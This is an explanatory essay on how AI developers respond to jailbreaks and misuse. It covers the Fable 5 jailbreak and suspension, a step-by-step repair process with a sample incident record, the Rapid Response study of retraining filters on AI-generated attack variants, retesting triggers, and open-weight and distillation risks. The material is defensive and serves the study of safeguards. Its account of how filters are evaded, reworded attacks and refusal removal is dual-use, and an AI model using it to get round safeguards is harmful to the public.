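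On 1 September, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for serious misuse and sends its warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* notes that OpenAI had announced a month earlier its own system for monitoring without retention.

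Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the new system entered public beta on 24 November. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention, so for about twelve weeks Anthropic accepted a gap in the protection it had called necessary in June.

Warning the customer works well when a thief has stolen a bank's access key, because the bank wants to stop the thief, but it works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. The biology platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its conversations, so Anthropic needs to check carefully who is eligible.

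### Fable 5's suspension and return

The US government imposed its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, when it learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. The length of the suspension depended on a government order, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

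The repair went through several steps, though Anthropic's account doesn't cover all of them in detail.

1. **Reproduce the jailbreak.** Besides identifying flaws for Amazon's researchers, Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit one. Every weaker model that Anthropic tried could write the same code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.
2. **Rate its severity.** Anthropic considered this jailbreak minor, though it had not yet drafted its severity scale.
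3. **Apply a temporary block.** A developer can refuse a whole category of requests or send them to an older model while it works on a better answer. In June the suspension made this unnecessary. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now plans to start temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.
4. **Search for variants.** An AI attacker rewords the jailbreak and tries it on other tasks, so that the repair covers more than the reported example.
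5. **Retrain the classifier or the model.** Anthropic's answer to the Amazon technique was a new classifier.
6. **Check for new false positives.** Anthropic accepted the new classifier's extra false positives and promised to reduce them.
7. **Add the case to the regression tests.** These are tests that a developer repeats on every new version to make sure that an old fault hasn't returned.

Anthropic also set up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a separate reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks. Since September, Anthropic has allowed searching source code for flaws. A regression test written in June might still check that this is blocked and report a fault where there is none, so each test needs to be labelled with the policy it enforces.

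A written record keeps these steps together. This one describes an imaginary jailbreak.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Bounty participant, received on day 1 |
| Affected versions | Public model, in the app and the API, with classifier version 12 |
| How to reproduce it | Instructions in a restricted file; worked in 14 of 20 attempts |
| Severity | Medium, because weaker models can do only part of the task |
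| Owner | One named engineer, with a named deputy |
| Temporary block | Older model answers similar requests; expires on day 14 |
| Deadline | Permanent repair by day 10 |
| Variants | 312 working variants found before the repair, 4 still working after it |
| False positives | Rose from 0.10% to 0.12% of harmless requests |
| Regression test | Must block under policy version 6 |
| Reopen if | The policy, the model or its tools change |

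The owner matters because several teams can see the same report and each assume another is handling it. The expiry date stops a crude temporary block from becoming permanent if nobody remembers to remove it.

### Repairing a classifier from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer can learn from a single successful attack. They used six jailbreak methods against three models, each protected by a filter on incoming requests. For each method, they gave a language model one working example and had it try 1,000 times to apply the method to other harmful requests. They then trained the filter on the results and on harmless conversations.

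The retrained filter cut the success rate of the same jailbreak methods by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. If both kinds had worked half the time before, the same methods would now work about 0.2% of the time and the altered versions about 3%. The filter refused harmless requests only slightly more often.

Most of the benefit came from the AI-written variants. When the team trained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with all the variants. Writing more variants helped more than using a better model to write them. Another defence, in which a model wrote text patterns to block, needed less computing power. It worked well against the original attack methods but much less well against altered versions of them.

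These models are now old, and the researchers chose the altered attacks themselves. Real attackers could study the repaired filter and design new attacks. Anthropic has since trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers on similar variations. Its June repair reached a similar success rate against the reported technique but increased false positives more noticeably.

Rapid repair also depends on noticing the attack. Suppose attackers use a jailbreak 20 times a day, and the developer takes five days to notice it and two more to block it. The attackers get 140 uses. Blocking it in one day instead of two would prevent only 20 of these, while noticing it after one day instead of five would prevent 80. As Peng and colleagues point out, rapid repair isn't enough if a single answer could cause great harm. It works much better against fraud or routine hacking than against biological weapons.

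### When to test again

A test result can stop being valid even if nobody reports a problem. OpenAI allows for risk assessments after deployment that draw on monitoring, but developers should also decide in advance which changes require new capability tests.

New tools are the clearest reason to test a model again. A model that could only chat during testing needs new tests before its developer lets it run programs or control a browser. Outsiders can also supply the tools. The spying group that Anthropic stopped in 2025 had to build its own software for automating attacks, but Anthropic says anyone can now download software that does much of the same work.

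Further training can add abilities or weaken refusals, even when the developer meant to improve something else. Developers therefore need to test both the model's abilities and its safeguards again. A quick automated comparison with the previous version can show whether a small update needs the longer tests.

Cheaper computation can make an unchanged model more dangerous. If an attack takes so many attempts that it costs $100,000, a novice with $30,000 can't afford it. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the same attack costs $10,000, which the novice can afford. Developers should therefore record how much each successful attack cost in testing and reassess the expensive ones when prices fall.

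### When the weights are public

All these repairs work because the developer controls access to the model. When Anthropic updates a classifier for Fable 5, the update applies to every user at once. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't make people switch, and it can't monitor or ban those who keep the old one. Anyone running a copy can also leave out any separate classifier and train away the model's refusals.

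Companies that run such a model for other people can still add filters and monitoring. This protects against users who lack the skill or equipment to run it themselves, but not against a well-equipped group. One of the weapons developers that Anthropic banned, a researcher in China building software to target air defences, was also running a model on an internal network, and banning the Claude accounts didn't remove access to that model.

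Keeping a model's weights secret is only a partial solution, because a rival can train its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. The copy can gain dangerous abilities even if few of the answers concern them, and Anthropic's safeguards don't carry over to it.

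A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to do most of its safety work beforehand. It should test versions of the model with refusals removed and further training in dangerous skills, because some users will have such versions. It also has to account for better tools and cheaper computation in later years, because it can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.
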